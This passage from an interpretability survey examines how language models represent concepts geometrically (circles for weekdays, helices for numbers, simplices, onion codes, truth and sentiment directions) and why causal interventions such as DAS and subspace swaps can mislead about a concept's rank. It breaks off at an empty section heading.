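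The model may still not do its arithmetic on the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant subspace from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. The model also got every month question right when the count didn't run past December, but only 55% right when it did. Rotating around a circle would make both equally easy.

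These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Engels and colleagues intervened at the word for the day, where Llama-3.1-8B also has the circle. Feucht and colleagues looked at the end of the prompt, where the model combines the day with the number. There the answer emerges at layer 18, but the circle doesn't appear until layers 22 to 25. The model may use the circle to store the input but not to compute the answer.

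Feucht and colleagues also used DAS, which needed more than two dimensions for good results. For weekdays, eight-dimensional subspaces reached an IIA of at least 0.98 for the starting day, the number of days to add and the answer. They tried every rank up to 8, and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. In 10 of the 12 searches, the best rank was the largest they tried, so these ranks may reflect the search limit more than the model.

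### A helix for numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as a generalised helix. They modelled the activation for a number a as a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair traces a circle once every T numbers. For whole numbers, the sine with T = 2 is always zero, so the fit has rank at most eight. The representation therefore uses about eight linear dimensions for one underlying variable.

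The extra dimensions make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart. If a model spreads 100 numbers evenly along a line from −1 to 1, 7 and 8 are 0.02 apart. On a circle of radius 1 that repeats every ten numbers, they are 0.62 apart. The circle puts 7 and 17 at the same point, but the other coordinates separate them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use the helix for accuracy, much as people add with digits instead of measuring lengths on a slide rule.

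To test the helix, they changed a number in the prompt, ran GPT-J on it, and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for the original number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer. The baselines were the original activation, its top nine principal components and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the best result at any layer.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
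|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Whether a is odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole activation, compared with 73% for the principal components. The two have nearly the same rank, so the difference comes from which directions they use. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

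The principal components did better than the helix on division, multiplication and solving for x, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the helix may miss structure that those tasks need. The estimate of eight dimensions therefore applies only to addition and subtraction with numbers below 100. GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently, so a wider range of numbers could need more dimensions.

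Feucht and colleagues found that the model also uses circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers when it adds days, months or hours. These take five dimensions in total, two each for periods 5 and 10 and one for period 2. Directions learned from ordinary addition could steer the answers to calendar questions, which is good evidence that the tasks share a representation. But the steering required enlarging the circles to ten times their usual radius, so something else in the activation probably also affects the answer.

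### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The models above are small open ones, but in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked at how it predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track the number of characters in the current line, even though it receives tokens of varying length. They found that it represents this count on a low-dimensional curved manifold. A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or surface, and this one is a curve along which the count increases.

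Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how far the line is from its limit. The model arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, which makes the final decision linear. For example, if one coordinate holds the number of characters left and another holds the length of the next word, the word fits when the second is no larger than the first, so the boundary between fitting and not fitting is straight. The count is curved, but a single direction across that boundary is enough for the decision. An intervention just before the decision could therefore succeed at rank one, while one on the count earlier in the model needs a higher rank.

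Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account with causal interventions. They also used the account to find "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the model's count. These illusions complement the interventions because they change only the text, so the model computes every activation itself.

### Moving along the curve or straight across it

If a representation is curved, researchers can move an activation from one value to another along the curve or in a straight line. The two paths differ only between their endpoints. In the seven-day example, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre of the circle. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for only the middle 29% of the line, where the activation is so close to the centre that it represents the day only weakly.

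Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities, then measured how far the outputs strayed from it under each kind of steering.

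They also ran the test in reverse. They took a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and measured how closely those activations followed the activation curve, using R², where 1 is a perfect match.

| Concept | Output distance, curved path | Output distance, straight path | R², path found from outputs | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
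| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve kept the model's outputs about 2.8 times closer to ordinary ones than steering along a straight line did. Probability moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. In a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, straight-line steering sometimes made the model predict words that weren't days.

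The experiment shows that choosing the right subspace isn't enough, because many points inside it don't correspond to any ordinary activation. It doesn't test low rank against high rank. The 64 dimensions are a preprocessing choice, and both the straight path and the curve fitted through the seven average activations stay in the flat space those averages span, which has at most six dimensions. Both paths give the same result for someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday.

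Other work suggests that the advantage of curved steering depends on how curved the representation is. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports the largest gains where curvature is high, and *PersonaManifold* (2026) finds that the straight and curved paths between personas nearly coincide where the manifold is almost flat. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the concept is the mean of a bell-shaped distribution that a model predicts. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the distribution much wider by the time the mean reached 500, while steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the width. Fitting a curve has its own difficulties, though. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) warns that language model activations probably violate the assumptions behind the theory of estimating manifolds from samples.

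A fitted curve also passes through points between the measured values, and these may not correspond to anything the model represents. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. When they steered around the circle at layer 2, the output stayed almost constant near each day and changed quickly in between. At layer 28 the output changed smoothly, but they argue that this reflects how close the layer is to the output, not a continuous representation of the week.

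Gupta and colleagues then looked at what the gaps between days might represent. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step in a direction outside the circle's plane moved it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

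When the prompt said a flight leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near the angle of one of the days and moved towards the centre, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. When the prompt favoured both days equally, the activation was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. So the plane seems to hold two variables, the day as the angle and the model's confidence as the distance from the centre, and a circle with one degree of freedom captures only the day.

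Gupta and colleagues note that the model's output scores for weekday names account for much, but not all, of the step pattern. They also found low sensitivity to small changes around each day, but caution that this may not be a reliable sign of an ordinary activation. The evidence that the gaps are empty is stronger because it doesn't rely on sensitivity. In web text, the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together, and once the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the activations fell into seven clusters.

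### Categories at the corners of a simplex

If the days are seven separate states, it is surprising that they fit in a plane, because unordered categories usually need more dimensions. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) represents each category, such as mammal, bird, reptile or fish, as a vector, and the concept as the shape with those vectors at its corners. The paper proves that k categories form a (k − 1)-dimensional simplex, provided that for any set of probabilities over the categories, some activation makes the model assign those probabilities. Three categories then form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. The paper tests this theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

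Their intervention adds a multiple of a category's vector, v, to the model's final activation. In slides on the same work, Choe and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding the "animal" vector after the words "I have a". Since the model scores each word by the dot product of the final activation with that word's vector, adding αv raises the score by α times the dot product of v with the word's vector. The theory predicts the same increase for every animal word. The intervention tests this prediction, but it can't show that the model uses the vector to reason about animals, because no later layers process the change.

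The simplex is weak evidence about the model. Any k points form a (k − 1)-dimensional simplex unless they fit in fewer dimensions, as when three points lie on a line. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied the same analysis to five categories of unrelated words, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and these categories also formed a simplex. The vectors for joy and sadness were also almost at right angles, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues likewise conclude that random data can produce similar results. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports a triangle for three languages and a tetrahedron for four, and the same control would help in interpreting those shapes.

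As with LEACE, a rank of k − 1 is therefore the default for k categories, and only a lower rank, such as two for the seven days, is informative about the model. Whether a subspace is "low-rank" should be judged against the number of categories as well as the size of the activation. Three dimensions are the maximum for four categories, even though they are few in an activation with thousands of entries.

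### Onion representations

The circles and helices refute only the claim that each concept takes one dimension. Engels and colleagues regard their circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Swapping or erasing that subspace still works if the researcher chooses a high enough rank.

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where no linear subspace is enough, whatever its rank. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to read a sequence of tokens and reproduce it, and first expected to find a separate linear subspace for the token at each position. They found that the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, instead store the token at each position at a different magnitude. They call this an "onion" representation because one can recover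 the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let each of three tokens be +1 or −1, and let the network store

h = 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃.

The sequence (+1, +1, +1) gives 7, and (−1, −1, +1) gives −5. h always has the same sign as the first token, because the other two terms add up to at most 3 in magnitude. After subtracting 4s₁, the sign of what remains gives the second token, and subtracting 2s₂ then leaves the third. A single dimension therefore holds three variables here, unlike a circle, which takes two dimensions for one variable.

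No linear swap can change one token and leave the others unchanged. To change the second token of (+1, +1, +1) to −1, the activation must go from 7 to 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. But there is only one direction to swap along, and taking its value from (−1, −1, +1) gives −5, which changes the first token as well. A working intervention must first decode the second token by peeling and then subtract 4, which is a nonlinear operation. In a network with more units, the same problem arises whenever the tokens share directions and differ only in scale, since any direction then carries information about several tokens.

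A researcher who tried only linear swaps on such a network might wrongly conclude that it doesn't store the individual tokens. Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. The larger networks they trained, with 128 to 1,024 hidden units, learned a separate linear subspace for each position. The small networks may therefore learn onions because they lack space. The larger networks' linear representations were also compatible with an onion-like mechanism, so finding a working subspace doesn't rule one out.

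## Concepts tested with more than one kind of intervention

When several methods find the same direction for a concept, how much their agreement adds to the evidence depends on whether they could have disagreed. The methods often use the same examples, assume that the concept is linear and fix the rank in advance. Sentiment, grammatical number and truth are good test cases because researchers have tried several methods on each.

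### Sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They filled a short movie-review template with positive or negative words and recorded the activations at the adjective. They then found a direction in five ways: the difference of means, the weights of a linear probe, the first principal component, the line between two clusters found without labels (k-means), and one-dimensional DAS.

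In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the difference of means had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the linear probe, 0.95 with the principal component, 0.87 with DAS and 0.83 with k-means. No method had a cosine similarity above 0.03 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy approximations of a single direction.

Much of this agreement would arise whatever the model did with sentiment. Suppose that the positive and negative words form two clusters of equal size, each with variance σ² in every direction, and that their means differ by d. The covariance of the activations is then σ²I + ¼ddᵀ, so the first principal component lies along d, the difference of means. The best linear probe also lies along d, as does the k-means line if the algorithm finds the two clusters. These four methods would agree just as well on any other property that split the words into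 two such clusters. DAS is the only one of the five methods that uses the model's output, so its cosines with the others, from 0.73 to 0.87, are more informative.

The effects of swapping differed much more than the directions did. The table gives the best result at any layer of Pythia-1.4B, on template reviews with new adjectives and on phrases from real reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A shift of 100% means the swap moved the model's preference between a positive and a negative word all the way to its value for the other prompt.

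| Method | Template, shift | Template, answers flipped | Treebank, shift | Treebank, answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, 1 dimension | 110% | 100% | 47% | 54% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 110% | 96% | 43% | 49% |
| DAS, 3 dimensions | 110% | 96% | 36% | 39% |
| Difference of means | 74% | 82% | 28% | 17% |
| Linear probe | 71% | 86% | 31% | 17% |
| k-means | 67% | 73% | 22% | 15% |
| First principal component | 63% | 73% | 18% | 12% |

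DAS had the largest effect partly because Tigges and colleagues trained it to maximize that effect. Let d be the difference between the source and base activations, and let g be the direction along which the output rises fastest. A swap along a direction v of length one changes the output by about (g·v)(v·d). Swapping along d gives g·d, the same as copying the whole activation. The product is largest when v lies halfway between g and d. With g = (1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8), copying the whole activation changes the output by 0.6, while a swap along the halfway direction changes it by 0.8. That direction has a cosine of 0.89 with d, about the same as the cosine between DAS and the difference of means. So the two methods can disagree this much, and DAS can change the output more than copying the whole activation does, even if the concept has only one dimension.

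Extra dimensions made DAS worse on the Treebank, probably because the search overfitted to the templates. None of the three subspaces flipped much more than half of the answers, so the drop doesn't show that real reviews need only one dimension.

Erasure gave similar results. Tigges and colleagues removed the DAS direction at every token and every layer of Pythia-2.8B, using Treebank reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, a loss of 76% of the margin above chance (50%). Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which suggests that the model collects sentiment information there before using it. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. The model therefore depends heavily on one direction per layer for this task, but the remaining 12 points above chance must come from something else.

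None of these methods could have found a second dimension that positive and negative words share, because all of them contrast the two. Tigges and colleagues did find a direction for emotionally charged words in general. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, positive words lie along x + y and negative words along x − y. Subtracting negative from positive gives 2y, so x cancels. One direction for positive words and another for negative words would describe the same plane equally well. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for extra dimensions by comparing positive and negative descriptions of the same event, to see whether the difference between them also depends on how the text uses sentiment.

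### Grammatical number and gender

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues used the model's own predictions, without a probe, to measure how much of a concept a direction carries, which flipping an answer doesn't reveal. They studied whether English verbs are singular or plural in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2, and whether French adjectives are masculine or feminine in a small French GPT-2. They set the rank at one less than the number of values a concept can take, which gives one dimension for each concept, and found each direction with LEACE.

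Correlations complicate the measurement. If a model writes "goes" and "walk" but never "go" or "walks", the choice of verb reveals the number. The part of the activation that encodes the verb then seems to contain all the information about number, even if a separate direction controls it. Guerner and colleagues break this link by combining the part of one text's activation along the direction with the rest of an unrelated text's activation. They then calculate what each part alone reveals about the next word. Ideally, all four measures in the table would be 1.

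| Measure | What it compares | Number, GPT-2 Large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | Concept information in the direction alone, as a share of the total | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Erasure | Concept information missing from the rest, as a share of the total | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Containment | Other information about the word missing from the direction, as a share of the total | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
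| Stability | Other information about the word kept by the rest, as a share of the total | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In the English models, the direction alone carries just over half the information about number, and the rest of the activation carries 22–24%. About a quarter is available from neither part alone. Guerner and colleagues can't tell whether the shortfall arises because LEACE picked up correlated features or because the model encodes number nonlinearly. A second linear dimension could also explain it, since they allowed only one.

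The single direction was nevertheless enough to control whether English verbs were singular or plural. Guerner and colleagues replaced the activation's component along this direction with values from texts that called for a singular or a plural verb. The models then chose the intended form almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct one. A direction can be enough for this even if the rest of the activation also carries information about number.

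The same procedure failed for French gender, where its success rate was lower than the model's accuracy after erasure. Guerner and colleagues attribute the failure to the French model, which is smaller and was trained on less data, and note that smaller English models also did worse on grammatical number. Because they fixed the rank at one, they can't rule out that French gender needs more dimensions.

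For sentiment about the food, service, noise and ambiance of restaurants, one direction alone carried between 9% and 97% of the information, depending on the aspect and the model. The method and the rank were the same throughout, so a successful rank-one erasure or swap for one concept is a poor guide to how much of the information about another concept a single direction carries.

The restaurant data also include reviews that people edited to change one aspect, such as the food, so INLP and LEACE can be compared against real changes to the text. The test measured how well interventions on the activations predicted the direction in which an edit changed a sentiment classifier's prediction, with an error of 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for no relation. For five-star ratings in BERT, erasing the aspect gave an error of 0.60 with INLP and 0.77 with LEACE. Using the same subspaces to set the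 aspect to its new value gave errors of 0.54 and 0.58. The gap between the methods therefore came mostly from using the subspaces to erase, and much less from which subspace each method had found. In GPT-2, INLP and LEACE agreed, but neither predicted the direction of the real change. All four errors were at least 0.99, although another method reached 0.59.

### Truth directions with the same accuracy and different effects

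*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared ways of finding a truth direction in LLaMA-2 models. Marks and Tegmark trained on statements that place a city in a country, then added the resulting vector to the activations at the end of a statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, which the model had to label true or false. In the table, 0 means that the vector had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

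| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Linear probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | Linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Linear probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
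| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on true and false statements classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model, intervening along the difference-of-means direction trained on cities had five to six times the effect of intervening along the linear probe's direction. Training tilts a linear probe's direction to avoid interference from other features, which improves classification but makes the direction a less accurate match for how activations change when truth changes.

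The disagreement is compatible with a single truth dimension. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same score on its own probe as the average true statement. If later layers use the linear probe's direction to represent truth, both vectors would have the same effect. If they use the difference of means, the linear probe's vector would have a smaller effect, equal to the other vector's effect times the squared cosine between the two directions. A cosine of 0.4 would give 16%, close to the observed ratio of 0.13 to 0.77 (about 17%). Marks and Tegmark don't report the cosine, so this is only a possible explanation.

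The last two rows of the table show why a large effect doesn't identify the concept. The text used for those rows contains no factual claims, only likely and unlikely endings, yet its difference of means moved the 13B model's answers more than halfway. On the Spanish statements, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so a vector for "probable" could be mistaken for a vector for "true". *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) uses the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where two explanations have equal causal effects, so the intervention can't determine which is right. Negated statements would make a better test. On the negated Spanish statements, the correlation is −0.89, so the two vectors should push the answers in opposite directions.

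### One dimension of truth or two

Negation also suggests a second dimension for truth, because probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this failure with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but true and false switch sides when the statements are negated.

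In the example below, the first coordinate is the general truth direction and the second is the direction that reverses. A probe trained only on affirmative statements projects activations onto (1, 2), the direction of the line through the first two activations.

| Statement | True? | Activation | Affirmative probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −2) | −5 |
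| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong. If the second coordinate were half as large, both would score zero, and if it were smaller still, the probe would get them right. A probe trained on all four statements can use the first coordinate alone, so one dimension is enough to read truth even in this example.

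More simply, the second coordinate is positive whenever the claim without the "not" is true, that is, whenever Paris is in the country named. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a similar feature, a close association between two things, to explain why statements about cities and their negations separated along different axes. On this reading, one dimension represents truth and the other represents a related concept.

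*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) supports this reading. It repeated the analysis on Llama-2 and found three orthogonal directions: one for truth, one for the truth of the claim without the negation, and one for whether the statement contains a negation. Four groups of statements span three dimensions by default, so the separate truth direction is more informative than the number of directions. The model must have combined the truth of the unnegated claim with the presence of "not", because if it had only stored each in its own dimension, true and false statements would have had the same mean and no linear probe could have separated them.

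In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the number of dimensions also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they measured how much of the variation related to truth each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions explained. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked nearly all negated statements the wrong way round, as in the table above. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the computation. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes for cities and their negations were first opposed, then orthogonal,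 then aligned.

Marks and Tegmark's interventions give some evidence about which dimension the model uses. A difference-of-means vector trained on cities alone contains both directions, but training on cities and their negations together cancels most of the reversing one. The vector trained on both had a larger effect in both models and for both kinds of change. If the reversing direction had helped the models label the Spanish statements, removing most of it should have weakened the vector. However, those statements were all affirmative, and the intervention covered layers where the reversing direction may already have been weak.

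Even the general direction may not cover every kind of truth. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger acknowledged that this direction could be a combination of other features. It still generalised well to new topics and to lies that a model told in realistic scenarios, where the classifier was 95% accurate. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic emerged in later layers than those for simple facts. They were also less stable from layer to layer, as were the directions for statements that require counting. A direction learned from facts about cities may therefore describe how a model stores the result of looking up a fact.

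There is still a reason to expect some truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that one can develop in a small transformer when true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. Information about whether the text has been accurate so far then helps the model predict what comes next.

Other measurements can seem to show a second dimension of truth when they don't. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a score of 0.938 for a single axis found without training and 0.989 for a full linear probe, where 0.5 is chance, and concludes that the axis discards information. But a linear probe for a yes/no label also reads the activation along one direction, so the gap shows only that the probe found a better direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained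 separate directions for "true" and "false" and found that together they have rank two. Any two directions have rank two unless they lie on the same line, and even small estimation errors would move them off that line. The paper also measured effective rank, which would be close to 1 for nearly opposite directions, and found 1.73 with one kind of probe and 1.93 with another. These values are better evidence that the directions differ, but how much they differ depends on the probe.

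### Refusal and spatial concepts

Early work on refusal found that a single direction was enough to change whether a language model refuses a request, and *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found several directions with largely independent effects. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied how steering for other traits can weaken refusal as a side effect. They say the true number of dimensions is unknown and use one, which was enough to undo most of the side effect in their tests.

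A probe that uses the whole activation can also decode a concept accurately when interventions find no usable subspace for it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested a spatial concept in two models trained on both text and images. Whole-activation probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer tested in both models. In Chameleon-7B, a one-dimensional probe was also perfect at the key layer, and an intervention along one dimension worked. In BAGEL, the one-dimensional probe reached only 73%, and neither one-dimensional nor higher-rank interventions had an effect specific to the spatial concept. BAGEL may use the concept in a form that these interventions can't reach, or it may hold the information without using it for the task.

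## Interventions that work without finding the model's own variable

An intervention can change a model's output exactly as a hypothesis predicts without changing the variable that the model normally uses. Sometimes the edit affects the output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, often by creating an activation that no ordinary input would produce. In other cases, the edit controls a variable that the model does use, but the variable means something different from what the researchers assumed. In both cases, the upper bound on r* still holds because some subspace of that rank produces the effect, but the bound no longer describes how the model represents the concept.

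### A dormant pathway in a three-unit network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the first problem with a network that copies its input. When the input is x, the three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

Only the third unit transmits the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input, but it is causally disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second unit has the largest output weight, so changing its value would change the output, but its value is zero for every input. Makelov and colleagues call this unit dormant.

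With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the third unit turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. But swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mix of the disconnected and dormant units, also gives 5. The source and base differ by 4 in the first unit, so they differ by 4/√2 along the mixed direction. Moving the base that far along the direction adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

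In this swap, the disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and changing the dormant unit affects the output. Swapping either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. A null-space component makes no difference to the effect of a steering vector, but it matters in a swap because the size of the change depends on the source and base values along the swapped direction.

If the direction makes an angle α with the disconnected unit, the effect is proportional to cos α · sin α, so an equal mix (α = 45 degrees) has the largest effect. DAS can converge on a mix like this if no other direction in the layer works better.

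### The position of a name in GPT-2 Small

To see whether this happens in a real model, Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Anna". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers read this information and copy the other name to the output. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found it contributes little.

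An MLP in this model computes 3,072 hidden units from the residual stream, multiplies them by an output matrix to get 768 numbers, and adds those back to the stream. The null space of the output matrix therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, so the hidden layer has many disconnected directions, which have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues ran one-dimensional DAS on the MLP's hidden layer and on the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both directions on new names and a new sentence template. They measured how much each swap lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A drop of 0% means no change, 100% means the model's preference disappears on average, and more than 100% means it reverses. They then removed each direction's null-space part and swapped along what remained.

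| What the swap copies | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction has a substantial effect, but most of it depends on the direction's null-space part, which cannot affect the output by itself. Swapping the whole hidden layer, which contains the direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The toy network behaves the same way if its first two units stand for the MLP and the third for the residual stream, which carries the signal past the MLP. Swapping both MLP units gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Removing the null-space part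 of the mixed direction leaves only the dormant unit, which is zero on both inputs, so swapping it has no effect.

The residual-stream direction passes the same test. No direction in the residual stream is in the null space of every later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the null space of the three heads that do most of the reading. Removing the part of the direction in that null space lowered the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The researchers also computed, without DAS, the direction along which those heads' attention shifts fastest between the two names. Its cosine with the residual-stream direction was 0.78, while random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

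The architecture is another reason to trust a swap in the residual stream more than one inside the MLP. Everything that earlier layers have computed at that position passes through the residual stream, so no copy of the signal can bypass a swap there. A swap inside the MLP leaves the original signal in the residual stream and adds a second one.

Using more dimensions doesn't solve the problem. With 100-dimensional subspaces, the effect rose to 62% in the MLP and 190% in the residual stream, but the MLP subspace still depended on its null-space part. The 190% effect also doesn't show that name position occupies more than one dimension, because a DAS swap can change the output more than copying the whole activation does (123.6% here).

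In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues paired the layer-8 MLP with an MLP that had random weights. They trained DAS on the random MLP's hidden layer and added the change in its output to the real MLP's output. The direction DAS found affected the answers even more than the original MLP direction did. So the success of DAS in this layer is very little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in any MLP between a component that writes a signal to the residual stream and one that reads it. The MLP's hidden units respond to the residual stream, so some directions in the null space will vary with the signal. Its output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that later layers read, so some hidden direction can imitate the signal. DAS can then find a direction that combines the two.

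### Changing a fact

The effect was stronger in a second task. Makelov and colleagues took pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knows, such as the cities where the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum stand, and trained one-dimensional DAS to make the model give one landmark's city when asked about the other. In many layers, they found an MLP direction that changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part, and copying the whole hidden layer had almost no effect.

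This may explain an earlier finding that ROME, which changes a fact by making a rank-one edit to an MLP's output matrix W, can succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. ROME replaces W with W + abᵀ, so it measures the hidden activation along b and writes the result along a. An activation edit along v measures along v and writes along Wv. Adding a vector from W's null space to v changes what the edit measures but not where it writes, so the two can be chosen almost independently. For layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues built activation edits that closely matched ROME's. Without their null-space parts, these edits closed less than a thousandth of the gap between the new answer's original probability and 1. A successful rank-one edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

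### The objection to the null-space test

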